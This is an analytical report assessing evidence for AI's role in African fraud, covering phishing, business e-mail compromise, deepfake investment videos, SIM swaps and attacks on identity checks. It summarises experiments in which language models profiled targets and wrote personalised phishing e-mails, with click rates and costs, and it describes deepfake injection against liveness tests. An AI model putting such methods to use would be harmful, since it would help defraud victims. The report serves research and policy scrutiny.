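AI's role in cybercrime is most plausible in crimes that rely mainly on persuasion. A fraudster needs a convincing message, voice or face, and generative AI can produce these cheaply. There is good evidence that criminals already use it in Africa to make fake videos of well-known people recommending investments, but the evidence for most other scams is weak.

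### Phishing, investment fraud, romance fraud and BEC

Phishing messages use false senders to obtain a password, personal data or a payment. Investment fraud involves selling a stake in something that does not exist or cannot earn what the seller promises. In romance fraud, the offender pretends to love the victim and then asks for money, perhaps for a hospital bill or a plane ticket. In business e-mail compromise (BEC), the offender poses as a superior or supplier and sends an employee a fake payment request. Unlike victims of investment or romance fraud, the employee is only doing a job, and the money belongs to the firm.

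Phishing is a technique and the other three are schemes, so one crime can fit several headings. Many BEC frauds begin with a phishing e-mail that steals a password. INTERPOL uses the term "romance baiting" for a mixture of romance and investment fraud in which the offender courts the victim and then recommends an investment. One police force might record such a case as romance fraud and another as investment fraud, so national figures for each type are hard to compare.

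### How a scam unfolds

A romance-baiting gang first needs to find people who will answer, and it rarely looks for a particular person. It can contact or advertise to thousands of people, then concentrate on those who respond. AI can generate the profile and its photographs and sort the replies. It adds less to the search itself, because social media companies already let advertisers choose an audience by age and interests.

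AI helps more with the first message. A fraudster in Lagos who knows no French can now write to someone in Abidjan in good French, and can send a different message to each person with almost no extra effort. The many French-language scams that INTERPOL reports in West and Central Africa are not evidence of AI use, though, because these regions have millions of French speakers, and the fraudsters among them don't need AI to write in French.

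Building trust takes the most work, because the conversation may go on for weeks. With a chatbot, one offender can keep up many conversations and keep track of what each victim has said. According to INTERPOL, offenders often meet their victims on Facebook and move them to WhatsApp for video calls. A video call used to be a fairly good test of whether the person in the photographs existed, but software that replaces a face during a live call has made it less reliable.

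Scammers do most of their persuading in conversation, before they ask for money. AI can write the request and help build a fake trading site, but criminals could already copy or buy such sites without it.

The gang then has to get the money into an account it controls and out again before the victim or the bank reacts. Gangs use shell companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and mules, who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on. A chatbot can write the fake job advertisement that recruits a mule, and AI can help to open accounts under invented names, but somebody still has to withdraw the cash and risk arrest. INTERPOL (2024) reported about 300 arrests and more than 720 blocked bank accounts in a 2024 operation against West African fraud syndicates.

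### How a BEC fraud unfolds

INTERPOL says that in business e-mail compromise (BEC), offenders identify staff who handle salaries or purchases, then break into an e-mail account by phishing or by trying passwords stolen elsewhere. They then send the finance department an urgent request, apparently from an executive, to "correct" payment details.

AI can do much of the research on targets. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which an AI agent searched the web for each university volunteer and wrote a profile. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases.

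AI's ability to imitate an executive's writing style is more useful to a fraudster who sends the payment request from a free account or a similar-looking address, because the text then has to be more convincing. A fraudster who controls the executive's real account can copy from years of genuine e-mails and reply within an existing conversation.

INTERPOL writes that AI now mimics executives' tone, internal jargon and signatures "with near-perfect fidelity", but gives no source for this. The claim is believable for tone, but an AI system needs examples to imitate a company's internal jargon, and a fraudster would usually get those from a mailbox they had already broken into.

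Voice and video can make the request more convincing. In the best-known case, which comes from outside Africa, fraudsters used a deepfake of the chief financial officer of the engineering company Arup to take 25 million dollars from the firm (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*). INTERPOL's section on BEC describes no African case of this kind.

Collecting the money, the last stage, is no easier than in other scams, and banks are more likely to notice the larger sums. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* (2025) lists a Nigerian BEC group whose methods include recruiting and managing mules in the United States. The group needs people near the victims' banks, however well written its e-mails are.

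### Where Microsoft's 54 per cent comes from

Microsoft writes in the same report that AI-automated phishing e-mails "achieved 54% click-through rates", compared with 12 per cent for standard attempts. The figures come from Heiding and colleagues' experiment, which Microsoft identifies only in an endnote to a later sentence about profits. Because the company screens 5 billion e-mails a day, a reader could easily assume that it had observed these rates in real attacks.

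Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and e-mail lists at universities, offering each a 5-dollar gift card or donation. The volunteers stated where they worked or studied and in what field. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing e-mails but did not mention phishing. They divided the volunteers at random into four groups of about 25.

The control group received an e-mail based on ordinary spam. E-mail programs kept blocking the original spam, so the researchers made it less suspicious until it got through. The final version mentioned a research seminar but otherwise contained almost nothing personal. Human experts wrote the second group's e-mail, which offered a research collaboration and was the same for everyone. For the other two groups, AI wrote an individual e-mail based on each person's profile, with some human help for one of the groups.

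The e-mails by human experts also got 54 per cent, and those by AI with human help got 56. Microsoft left out both results. Together, the results show that AI matched experts at writing a targeted e-mail, and that targeted e-mails worked much better than poorly targeted spam. Microsoft presents the difference between 12 and 54 per cent as AI making a phishing e-mail 4.5 times as effective, which the experiment does not show.

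The groups were also small, and only three people clicked in the control group and 13 or 14 in the AI group. By a standard calculation, the true click rate among similar volunteers could be from about 35 to 72 per cent for the AI e-mails and from about 4 to 30 per cent for the control e-mail. Because these ranges do not overlap, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the volunteers had just signed up to receive e-mails based on their interests, so they were probably more likely to click than an accountant in Dakar would be.

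The claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable comes from the same source. Heiding and colleagues calculated the figure with an economic model of campaigns against large groups and did not observe any criminal's earnings. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), published in a scientific journal in June 2026, reports the same experiment, with the same 101 participants and click rates, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

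### A larger trial

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested AI phishing on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. They searched the web for each employee's e-mail address, then had AI turn the results into a profile and write an e-mail based on it. A senior researcher wrote another 100 personalised e-mails by hand, taking five minutes to research and two minutes to write each one.

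| Type of e-mail | Heiding and colleagues, clicks | Czybik and colleagues, clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Generic or barely personalised, by humans | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Personalised, by humans | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personalised, by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised, by AI with human help | 56% | not tested |

(Czybik and colleagues' 10.0 per cent is a share of e-mails sent, while their other rates are shares of e-mails delivered. As a share of those delivered it would be 10.4 per cent.)

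The researcher did much better than AI in this trial, but AI was far quicker. It took about 45 seconds and 3 US cents per e-mail on one rented graphics processor. At that speed it would produce 80 e-mails an hour and, at a click rate of 10 per cent, get eight clicks. The researcher wrote fewer than nine an hour and got about two clicks from them. A gang using AI would therefore get nearly four times as many clicks per hour, without paying anyone to write.

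Czybik and colleagues overstate the effect of AI personalisation when they conclude that it almost triples the click rate, because the groups they compared were different. Everyone sent a personalised e-mail had some information about them online, which the AI needed. Most people sent a generic one had none, and they clicked less often. The researchers also sent generic e-mails to 600 employees who did have information online. On average, these employees clicked about 6.8 per cent of the time on the AI-written generic e-mail and 4.9 per cent on the human-written one. The rate for AI-personalised e-mails was about one and a half times the first figure and double the second. This correction is uncertain because the groups of employees with information online had only about 100 people each.

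Giving the AI more information about a person did not make its e-mails more effective either. Employees with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3 per cent of the personalised e-mails, half the rate of those with the shortest. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI paraphrased long profiles more and kept less closely to the facts in them. People with a large public presence may also be warier of e-mails from strangers.

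Several features of the trial probably kept the rates low. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and it trains them regularly. The AI models were small enough to run on a single processor, and criminals in late 2026 can use much better ones. However, the university told its spam filter to let the e-mails through, which would have raised the rates. This effect may have been small, because the university's security systems flagged only one of 3,949 e-mails when the researchers tested those systems against the attack.

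In earlier trials reviewed by Czybik and colleagues, click rates for AI-written phishing e-mails varied with the setting, so no single percentage can describe how well AI phishing works. In one trial with 112 participants, e-mails written by GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44 per cent, and those written by humans up to 79 per cent. In another, with 36,699 recipients in organisations of different sizes, click rates for AI-written e-mails exceeded 30 per cent, particularly in smaller companies.

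*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured participants' opinions of phishing e-mails, not whether they clicked. E-mails that AI had written from social media data scored an average of 4.17 for realism, compared with 3.77 for a collection of other phishing e-mails. The more personal an AI e-mail seemed, the less suspicious participants found it. But people who are rating e-mails are already paying attention to them, unlike phishing victims.

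### Why a click is not a loss

Neither Heiding and colleagues nor Czybik and colleagues tried to obtain a password or any money. Their links led to a survey or a page of security advice. A real phisher also needs the person who clicked to enter a password, and that password has to be enough to open the account. Microsoft states that multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code, blocks more than 99 per cent of unauthorised attempts to log in. A phisher who does get into an account still has to find something worth stealing and get the money out.

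Suppose a gang sends 10,000 e-mails, one in ten people who click enters a password, and one in 20 of those passwords leads to a payment. A click rate of 4 per cent gives the gang 400 clicks, 40 passwords and two payments. A rate of 10 per cent gives it 1,000 clicks, 100 passwords and five payments. In this example, losses rise in proportion to clicks.

Losses may rise more slowly than clicks. People who click only on a well-written personal message may be more careful than those who click on anything, so a smaller share of them might go on to enter a password. The gang may also have only enough mule accounts to receive two large payments before the banks close them. The other three payments would then bring it nothing, and AI would have increased clicks without increasing losses.

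Click rates could, however, understate AI's contribution to long romance frauds, because they measure only the first contact. A chatbot that keeps a victim talking for two months might add far more to the loss than one that writes a good opening line. Testing this ethically would be hard, since researchers would have to make people fall in love with a fictitious person.

### The deepfake videos from Uganda and elsewhere

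The deepfake investment video that INTERPOL reports from Uganda shows Sudhir Ruparelia, one of the country's richest businessmen, whom the report identifies only in a footnote. Watchdog Uganda (2025) reported his warning about the video on 2 April 2025. In the video, he appears to claim that the government is hiding a scheme that turns 915,000 Ugandan shillings into as much as 10 million a month, about eleven times the investment (The Capital Times, *Dr. Sudhir Ruparelia Disowns Deepfake Scam Video, Warns Public Against AI-Driven Fraud*).

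INTERPOL's figure of more than 2 million dollars in losses remains unconfirmed. Its footnote cites an article in CEO East Africa whose title is about Ruparelia's warning to the public, not a police investigation or a count of victims. A warning about a video that is still circulating would be unlikely to give the final losses.

The entry payment of 915,000 shillings was worth about 250 dollars at the time, so losses would have reached 2 million dollars if about 8,000 people had paid it. Fewer victims would have been enough if some paid more, as victims of such schemes often do. The figure is therefore possible, but to support it INTERPOL would need to publish the number of victims or the records of the accounts that received the money.

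In March 2026, Eagle Online's *IT IS A SCAM* (2026) reported that fraudsters had used Ruparelia's face in another AI video, in which he seemed to endorse a platform called OredexiaMarket. The video imitated a news report.

Moonstone's *Ramaphosa deepfake scam highlights rising threat of AI-driven investment fraud* reports that South Africa's Financial Sector Conduct Authority warned about fabricated videos of President Cyril Ramaphosa and others. The platform in the videos promised 13,000 to 17,000 rand a day on an investment of 4,500 rand, which is also roughly 250 dollars. The similarity could mean that fraudsters in different countries buy the same ready-made scheme and add a local face, although 250 dollars may just be a sum that many people can afford.

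The Nigerian media executive Mo Abudu gave the most specific account of how such a video was made. News Times' *Mo Abudu Disclaims AI-Generated Deepfake Video* (2026) reports that fraudsters altered footage of an interview she gave in Abu Dhabi in March 2023 so that she appeared to promise Nigerians 700,000 naira a day. Anyone can compare the video with the original interview. A celebrity's denial alone shows that an endorsement is false, but not which tools the fraudsters used.

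AI use is therefore better documented in these investment scams than in any other fraud in this section. How much it adds to losses is less clear. Fraudsters put invented quotations next to photographs of celebrities long before deepfakes, and some people believed them. A deepfake video of Ruparelia speaking is surely more convincing than a photograph, but no published figures compare what the two kinds of advertisement earn.

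### Romance fraud and scam centres

The clearest report of AI in a romance fraud with an African connection is OECD's *AI Deepfake Scam Impersonates Dubai Prince, Defrauds Victims* (2026). It describes fraudsters, some with links to Nigerian syndicates, who used deepfakes to pose as the Crown Prince of Dubai in live video calls. If this is accurate, AI was close to necessary for the calls, because few accomplices could pass for such a well-known man. But the report is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, and it does not give the share of offenders who were in Nigeria.

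Scam centres run many romance and investment frauds. INTERPOL describes these centres as criminal enterprises with their own supply chains for recruitment, technology and money laundering, and says that some in West Africa pose as financial technology start-ups. They divide labour as legitimate call centres do, so one person can find the victims, another can keep up the conversation, and a third can arrange the payment.

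INTERPOL also defines scam centres as places that hold people against their will and force them to take part in fraud, so the workers are victims as well as the people they defraud. The officials behind the survey's 72 per cent figure probably did not all use such a narrow definition. An official might well report a scam centre after police raided a rented house where ten fraudsters worked willingly. INTERPOL does not state how many countries had found forced labour, so the survey does not show how common it is in African centres.

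INTERPOL's sources for this part of the report are also weak. The footnote to the sentence about supply chains leads to an Al Jazeera article whose title is about Nigerians who lost money in a Ponzi scheme.

INTERPOL says that scam operations now use AI for personalised messages, cloned voices and fake testimonials, but it does not link any of these uses to a particular African scam centre. The fullest press account of the Zambian investment fraud describes young workers reading from scripts. AI use in African scam centres is so far mostly an assumption, though a reasonable one, because members of cybercrime forums already describe using chatbots and cloned voices in romance scams.

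If the centres adopt AI widely, forced labour could fall or rise. If a chatbot helps each worker handle 20 conversations instead of five, a gang could keep its income with a quarter of the staff, or keep all its workers and try to defraud four times as many people. Translation software would also let traffickers recruit in more countries, because captives would not need to speak the scam victims' language.

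Much online fraud needs neither captives nor deepfakes. Police in Ghana broke up a network that used professionally designed websites and apps to imitate well-known fast-food brands, took payments and never delivered the food. It defrauded more than 200 people of over 400,000 dollars, according to INTERPOL's *574 arrests and USD 3 million recovered in coordinated cybercrime operation* (2025). The network may have used AI to help build the websites and apps, but INTERPOL does not mention AI in its announcement.

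### The attempted fraud in Senegal

The same announcement includes the largest African BEC case in INTERPOL's report. Fraudsters got into the internal e-mail system of a major petroleum company in Senegal, posed as executives and authorised a 7.9 million dollar transfer. The company detected the scheme, and the Senegalese authorities froze the destination accounts before anyone could withdraw the money. This happened during Operation Sentinel, which ran in 19 African countries in October and November 2025.

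The fraudsters had found the right company, entered its system and produced a convincing instruction. They failed because they could not empty the accounts in time, a problem that better writing would not have solved.

INTERPOL tells the story in its 2026 report shortly after stating that offenders use AI to write BEC e-mails, so a reader could take it as an example of that. Neither account says that these fraudsters used AI. They had access to the company's e-mail system and could probably see how its executives wrote, so they would have had less need for AI.

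INTERPOL also writes that the operation revealed offenders in Africa targeting victims in Europe and North America, but the intended victim in this case was a company in Senegal. The attempted theft of the 7.9 million failed because the authorities stopped the transfer. INTERPOL puts the losses in all the cases investigated during Operation Sentinel at more than 21 million dollars, but does not state whether that includes the 7.9 million.

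The evidence on established BEC groups does not suggest that they rely on AI either. Microsoft profiles four active groups, all Nigerian, and its summaries of their methods mention bought phishing services, copied e-mails, rented computers and money laundering, but not AI. The summaries are only a few lines long, so the groups may well use chatbots anyway. But all four have been active since 2021 or earlier, before the release of ChatGPT, so they must have been able to deceive companies without it. In complaints to the FBI in the United States, only about one BEC victim in 180 mentioned AI.

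BEC is a serious crime whether or not AI is involved. It made up only 2 per cent of the threats that Microsoft observed worldwide, but was the outcome of 21 per cent of attacks, compared with 16 per cent for ransomware. INTERPOL repeats the 21 per cent in its overview of Africa without saying that the figure is global. It also calls BEC the most financially damaging form of attack, but Microsoft's section on BEC compares how often attacks occur, not how much they cost.

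### Which region has the most BEC

INTERPOL contradicts itself on where African BEC comes from. Its regional overview calls West Africa "the most active region for BEC detections". Four pages later, it reports that 70 per cent of TrendAI's BEC detections originated in South Africa and 29 per cent in Nigeria, which would put Southern Africa's share at 70 per cent or more and West Africa's at 30 per cent at most.

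The two statements have different sources. INTERPOL cites Microsoft's report for the first, but Microsoft's pages on business e-mail compromise do not rank African regions. According to those pages, one of the four Nigerian groups operates in Nigeria, one in South Africa, one in the United Arab Emirates, and one in Türkiye and northern Cyprus. INTERPOL may have confused the offenders' nationality with their location. Its description of the group in South Africa does not mention that the members are Nigerian.

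TrendAI's percentages are also a doubtful guide. South Africa and Nigeria together account for 99 per cent, yet INTERPOL writes that BEC "proliferated" in Central Africa, and its leading case took place in Senegal. This concentration probably reflects where TrendAI has customers, or where e-mail servers are, at least as much as where fraudsters live. Phishing data from another company, SOCRadar, are similarly odd, with 22 per cent of African detections in Mauritius, which has less than a thousandth of the continent's population.

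INTERPOL does not explain how TrendAI decided where an e-mail originated. If the company used the location of the sending computer, a fraudster in Lagos who rented a computer in Johannesburg would count as South African. This could happen often, since Microsoft lists rented remote computers among the methods of two of the four groups it describes. Records of arrests and of the accounts that received the money would better show where the offenders are.

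## Fake identities and mobile money fraud

Mobile money is an account that people open with a phone company and use from an ordinary mobile phone, often without having a bank account. A customer gives cash to an agent, usually a small shop, which credits the same amount to the customer's phone number. The customer can then send the money to another number, pay bills with it or turn it back into cash at another agent. The best-known service is Kenya's M-PESA, which the phone company Safaricom started in 2007. According to TechCabal's *The telecom that built a bank by accident* (2025), M-PESA has over 90 per cent of the country's mobile money market and is the main way most Kenyans move, borrow and store money.

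The phone number therefore serves as a bank account number. It also helps prove the customer's identity, because banks and other services text login codes to it. A fraudster can profit by taking over somebody's existing number, or by registering a new one under a false name and using it to borrow money. AI could help with either, but the best-documented African cases involve stolen identity numbers, deceived shopkeepers and dishonest staff.

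### Four kinds of identity fraud

Identity theft means using a real person's details without permission, for example to take out a loan in their name. A synthetic identity is an invented person assembled from real and fabricated data, such as a genuine identity number with a made-up name and an AI-generated face. In an account takeover, the fraudster gets into an existing account. One way to do this is a SIM swap, which moves the victim's phone number to a SIM card the fraudster controls.

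| Method | Who is likely to notice first | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | The real person, when a lender demands repayment | An altered document or an imitation of the person's face |
| Synthetic identity | The lender, when nobody repays | A face and documents for the invented person |
| Account takeover | The account holder | An imitation of the holder's face or voice |
| SIM swap | The holder, whose phone loses its connection | Little, if shop or call-centre staff believe the fraudster |

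Safaricom counts SIM swaps, fake identity documents and collusion between employees and outsiders all as identity theft, according to TechCabal's *Safaricom fires 113 employees over fraud as internal cases rise* (2025). An increase in that category could therefore come from AI-made documents or from bribery.

### How an identity check works

Before a bank opens an account or a phone company issues a SIM card, it has to verify the customer's identity through a know-your-customer (KYC) check. When the customer applies on a phone, the check usually has three steps. First, the customer photographs an identity document, and software checks it for signs of tampering and may look up its number in a government database. The customer then takes a selfie, which the software compares with the photograph on the document or in the database. Finally, a liveness test is meant to confirm that a living person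 is in front of the camera, for instance by asking the customer to turn their head.

A fraudster can defeat the first step with a stolen or altered document. TechArena (2026) reported that the identity-checking company Smile ID suspected fraud in 24 per cent of the checks it rejected in East Africa in 2025. Nearly 60 per cent of those suspected frauds involved problems with the document, such as a replaced portrait in an otherwise unchanged layout.

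The strength of the face match depends on what the software compares the selfie with. If it uses only the photograph on the document, an AI-generated face can match a forged document even though the person does not exist. If it uses the government's own photograph, an invented person has no record to match, so the fraudster has to imitate a real person or get a false record into the database.

A fraudster might try to pass the liveness test by showing the camera a deepfake video, or by feeding the video straight into the software, which is known as an injection attack. Companies therefore also check whether the phone and its camera are genuine.

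The criminal can avoid all this by paying a real person to open the account. IT-Online reported that in a survey by Sumsub, another identity-checking company, one in four respondents said someone had personally targeted them for "money muling". A mule's document, face and liveness are all genuine, so even a perfect identity check would approve the account.

### SIM swaps in Kenya

Identity fraud such as SIM swapping can require little technology. INTERPOL writes that attackers often take over a number by deceiving a phone company's customer service staff. ENACT (2025), a research project on organised crime in Africa, describes how fraudsters in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tell street vendors of SIM cards that their own phones have been stolen. One victim said that a caller posing as an Airtel agent asked him for five numbers he would like to call free of charge. The caller used them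 to swap his SIM card and then asked his contacts for money, sometimes as much as 10,000 dollars.

INTERPOL reports that SIM swap fraud in Kenya "surged by 327 per cent" in 2025, with more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards issued and an estimated 3.8 million dollars drained from mobile wallets. Its footnote cites a story by the broadcaster Capital FM, republished by allAfrica. In that story, 327 per cent is the increase in investigations at Safaricom, which rose from 11 to 47. The story contains neither of the other two figures.

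The 47 investigations may have been of Safaricom's own employees. People Daily's *Safaricom fires 113 staff amid strengthened governance and ethics measures* reports that Safaricom investigated 113 cases, some involving SIM swap fraud, in its 2025 financial year and dismissed 113 employees as a result. If the 47 are among those cases, the increase is in the number of staff Safaricom caught, which would also rise if the company looked harder. That financial year ended in March 2025, so it includes only three months of the year to which INTERPOL assigns the figure.

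The figure of 123,000 probably comes from a different crime. *Hearing of Sh500m Fuliza fraud case set for July 17* (Bogeta, 2025) reports that Kenyan detectives found over 123,000 phone numbers that had been used in January 2022 to borrow from Fuliza, the overdraft service for M-PESA customers, and had then become unreachable. The suspects allegedly registered SIM cards with fraudulent identity numbers, repaid a few small loans to build up credit, borrowed as much as they could and abandoned the SIM cards. The police statement in KICTANet's *FULIZA LOSES CLOSE TO SH 500 MILLION TO SCAMMERS* gives the same number of SIM cards. Fuliza's loss of slightly less than 500 million shillings was worth 3.8 million dollars at 2025 exchange rates.

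Two matching figures from one case are unlikely to be a coincidence, especially as the case was before a Nairobi court in July 2025. If this is the origin, INTERPOL placed a 2022 fraud in 2025, described false registrations as SIM swaps, and reported a lender's loss as money taken from customers' wallets. Even the 123,000 may overstate the number of fraudulent cards. Investigators for the state's Assets Recovery Agency said the accused network had illegally registered over 19,000, according to a court judgment published by Kenya Law (2024).

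The figures also do not fit what is known about SIM swaps. TechTrendsKE's *SIM Swap Fraud in Kenya* reports that Safaricom handles nearly 28,000 swap requests a day, most of them presumably from people who have lost or replaced a phone. Safaricom put malicious swaps at 40 in every 750,000. At that rate, about 550 swaps a year would be malicious, which is more than ten times the number of investigations but less than half a per cent of 123,000.

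Fraud against Kenyan mobile banking customers has nevertheless grown. Mwanaspoti's *How Kenyans lost Sh491m, cryptos via SIM hijack*, which repeats INTERPOL's figures, also reports that criminals took 810.68 million shillings through mobile banking in 2024, up from 182.41 million in 2023. The 2024 amount, roughly 6.3 million dollars, is more than INTERPOL's total, but it covers every method of theft.

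Safaricom's main defence is to let software decide which SIM swaps to allow, so fraudsters gain less by persuading an employee. The system makes 18 checks, including whether the phone is abroad and how the device has been used, and the company says fraudulent swaps have fallen by 65 per cent. Kenya's courts have given companies another reason to improve their checks. In a case reported in TechCabal's *Kenyan court holds banks, telcos liable over $34,000 SIM swap fraud*, a High Court judge upheld a ruling that made Safaricom pay about 60 per cent of a customer's loss and the bank about 40 per cent.

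### What identity-checking companies measured

AI plays a clearer part in attempts to pass remote identity checks. The sevenfold rise in deepfake incidents that INTERPOL cites comes from Smile ID (2025), which analysed over 110 million checks made in Africa in 2024. The company's summary does not give the number of incidents. Onukwue (2025) reported in *Surge in deepfakes heightens fraud risk for African businesses* that the rise came in the second half of the year. Unusually few incidents earlier in the year would therefore be enough to exaggerate it.

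Tech Labari's *Smile ID’s 2025 Fraud Report* credits biometric verification (checks of faces or fingerprints) with cutting Smile ID's overall fraud rate in KYC checks by four percentage points to 25 per cent in the same year. Deepfakes could have multiplied while identity fraud as a whole became less common.

Sumsub (2025) published much lower fraud rates in its report for 2025 to 2026, with 2.2 per cent worldwide and 5.0 per cent in Tanzania, the highest rate in Africa. The tenfold difference may be partly because Smile ID calculates some of its rates, including the one for East Africa, from rejected checks only.

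Sumsub reports large increases in deepfakes, including 967 per cent in Zambia and 317 per cent in Tanzania. But deepfakes made up only 0.71 per cent of fraud attempts in Tanzania, according to *African economies face uneven fortunes in combating fraud* (Sibanda, 2025). If Sumsub's fraud rate is a share of all checks, that is about one deepfake in 2,800 checks. In Kenya, where deepfakes made up nearly 10 per cent of attempts, it would be about one in 430.

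Published shares vary so much largely because companies divide by different totals.

| Source | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Sumsub, Tanzania, 2025 | 0.71% deepfakes | fraud attempts |
| Juniper Research, forecast for 2026 | 1% deepfakes | failed identity checks worldwide |
| Sumsub, Kenya, 2025 | nearly 10% deepfakes | fraud attempts |
| Entrust, 2026 edition | 20% deepfakes | biometric fraud attempts worldwide |
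| Smile ID, South Africa, 2025 | 22% AI-generated impersonation | fraud cases |
| Smile ID, Africa, 2025 | 69% AI manipulation | confirmed biometric fraud cases |

The Juniper forecast appears in Tredger (2026), *SA a hotbed for AI deepfake fraud, warns LexisNexis Risk Solutions*. The global share for biometric fraud comes from Entrust's *Identity Fraud Report*, and the last row comes from TechCabal's *69% of Africa’s biometric fintech fraud is now AI-generated, says report*. A company that counts only confirmed attacks on face checks will find a higher share of AI use than one that also counts forged documents.

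The most misleading of the 2026 figures is in the headline of Biometric Update's *87% of failed biometric verifications in Southern Africa due to AI spoofing*. WeeTracker's *South Africa’s Deepfake Fraud Rate Highest In Africa* (2026) splits the 87 per cent into 47 per cent of cases where the applicant's face did not match the claimed identity and 40 per cent that were spoofing attacks, or attempts to trick the check. Anyone who holds up a stolen identity card and shows their own face will fail to match it, with no AI involved. Some spoofing also needs no AI, such as showing the camera a printed photograph.

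Newer figures from Sumsub still mainly show growth. The Herald Ghana's *Deepfake incidents rise 88% in Nigeria, 74% in Ghana* (2026) also reports a 291 per cent increase in Côte d'Ivoire. Africa Business' *Africa Becomes Global iGaming Fraud Hotspot as AI-Driven Identity Fraud Surges* (2026) gives an actual fraud rate for online gambling of 2.54 per cent in Africa in the first quarter of 2026, against 1.14 per cent in Europe.

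All these companies sell identity checks or fraud detection, and the web page for Smile ID's *2026 Digital Identity Fraud in Africa Report* (2026) also promotes its risk-scoring product. The companies have data that no university or police force can match, but they also have a reason to publicise a sevenfold increase more than a share below 1 per cent. Their results also differ. Sumsub found that fraud in Africa rose by 9.3 per cent in 2025, while TransUnion's *H1 2026 Update* (2026) reported that suspected digital fraud declined to 2.6 per cent of activity. The two firms serve different customers, so both results may be correct.

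Commercial claims can also get mixed up with police claims. Mastercard supplied data for INTERPOL's 2026 report and sells identity services with Smile ID. Crediting INTERPOL, it writes that deepfakes, synthetic identities and account takeovers make up more than 30 per cent of reported crime in parts of East and West Africa. The figure closely resembles one in INTERPOL's 2025 edition, but that was officials' estimate for all cybercrime.

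Surveys of businesses are better at measuring confidence than fraud. Tredger (2026) reports in *AI fraud fears surge in SA* that 22.9 per cent of 200 South African firms rated their identity checks "very effective", down from 24.5 per cent in 2024. In a survey of that size, the difference is about three firms. iiDENTIFii, an identity-checking company, commissioned the survey.

### Can synthetic identities beat biometric checks?

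In its report, INTERPOL describes synthetic identities as personas made with AI "to bypass even advanced biometric verification systems", which could describe only what criminals intend. In the press release, INTERPOL makes the stronger claim that these personas "can bypass" such systems, and writes that criminals have used them to open bank accounts, secure mobile loans and register SIM cards. It doesn't name any bank or type of biometric system, or give the number of accounts.

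Some attempts plausibly succeed. Smile ID attributes millions of dollars in losses to sophisticated attacks on biometric checks, and an invented person can pass a weak check that compares a selfie only with the customer's own document. But most published figures describe attempts that the companies noticed. A fraudster who passes the check looks like an ordinary customer until the account is misused, and perhaps even afterwards. To calculate a success rate, a company would need to trace fraudulent accounts back to the original check, or have testers attack its system and count how often they get through. Neither INTERPOL's report nor the companies' published summaries give such a rate for African banks or phone companies.

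Even a very low success rate could be profitable. In one month of 2025, Smile ID found 100 real faces used in more than 160,000 attempts, or about 1,600 attempts per face. If its checks had stopped 99.9 per cent of those attempts, about 160 would still have succeeded. Each selfie may look genuine on its own, but a company can defend against this fraud by comparing attempts across many customers to see when the same face keeps returning under different names.

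These were real faces, which fits poorly with INTERPOL's statement that criminals have moved from stealing credentials to creating entirely synthetic identities. Sumsub's July 2026 findings on gambling, reported by IT-Online, also suggest that criminals increasingly use other people's genuine credentials instead of fabricating documents. Sumsub's earlier global report gives INTERPOL some support, since synthetic identities were the most common scheme, at 21 per cent, among frauds in which the applicant is the fraudster. But only about one in 50 forged documents was AI-generated in 2025, up from almost none the year before.

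Stronger checks at registration would still miss much of the fraud. In 2024, Smile ID recorded four times as many fraud attempts when existing users logged in or confirmed their identity as when new users registered.

### SIM registration in Nigeria and Tanzania

INTERPOL recommends that governments require biometric checks whenever someone registers a SIM card. Such checks can still make fraud harder, even though the same report describes criminals defeating advanced biometrics. The alleged Fuliza fraud relied on false identity numbers, and a face check against government records would have made it much harder to register thousands of cards.

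Nigeria requires people to link their SIM cards to their national identification number. INTERPOL writes that this policy significantly reduced fraud in 2024, but the title of the Punch newspaper article it cites is about the 59.7 million phone lines that the policy "erased", not about fraud. Sumsub does report that Nigeria's identity fraud rate fell by 54 per cent, to 2.7 per cent, and credits the SIM policy together with action against cybercrime, but this fall came in 2025. It implies a rate of about 5.9 per cent in 2024, higher than Sumsub's rate for any African country in 2025.

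The policy could have taken a year to work. But Sumsub's rates also fell by 42 per cent in Kenya and 60 per cent in Algeria, so something other than Nigeria's policy must have reduced fraud in those countries or changed which customers Sumsub checked. The SIM policy probably helped, but nobody has separated its effect from those of other causes.

The evidence from Tanzania is weaker. INTERPOL reports a 19 per cent reduction in mobile fraud attempts "following stricter SIM registration enforcement", but the title of the article it cites attributes the drop to better awareness and reporting. In the same report, INTERPOL lists Tanzania among the places identity fraud moved to in 2025 and describes "similar patterns" there to Kenya's surge in SIM swaps. Attempts reported to phone companies could fall while fraud against banks rose, but INTERPOL does not explain how the three statements fit together.

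### People without papers and databases worth stealing

Strict registration can cut off people who have done nothing wrong. In Kenya, some refugees used SIM cards registered with borrowed Kenyan identity cards, which look much the same in a company's records as cards that fraudsters registered in strangers' names. International Rescue Committee's *Kenyan Government Tells Refugees to Stop Using SIM Cards* explains that regulations from 2025 prohibit the practice but allow refugees to register with their own refugee identity card. Accepting more kinds of document is the most direct way to reduce this exclusion, though it does not help people who are still waiting for a document. In Nigeria, the 59.7 million erased lines could include those of fraudsters, unused lines and those of people who lacked the required identity number. Without knowing how many fell into each group, we cannot tell whether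 the total represents a success or a serious loss of access to phones and money.

Regulators could also let people with weak identity documents open accounts with low limits. This would preserve their access and keep the loss on any one account small, but it is less effective against gangs that open accounts in bulk, because they can take a small amount through each one. If the Fuliza figures are right, the average loss was only about 31 dollars per phone number.

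The other objection is that linking phones, faces and identity numbers creates records that criminals want to steal. INTERPOL reports that data breaches have exposed biometric information and the links between identity numbers and SIM cards. S2W, which monitors trade in stolen data, recorded a 62 per cent increase in African material on hidden forums, mainly identity documents, SIM card PINs and account details. Kenyan detectives suspect that the alleged leader of the Fuliza fraud gained access to the national registration database, in which case records meant to expose false identities helped to create them.

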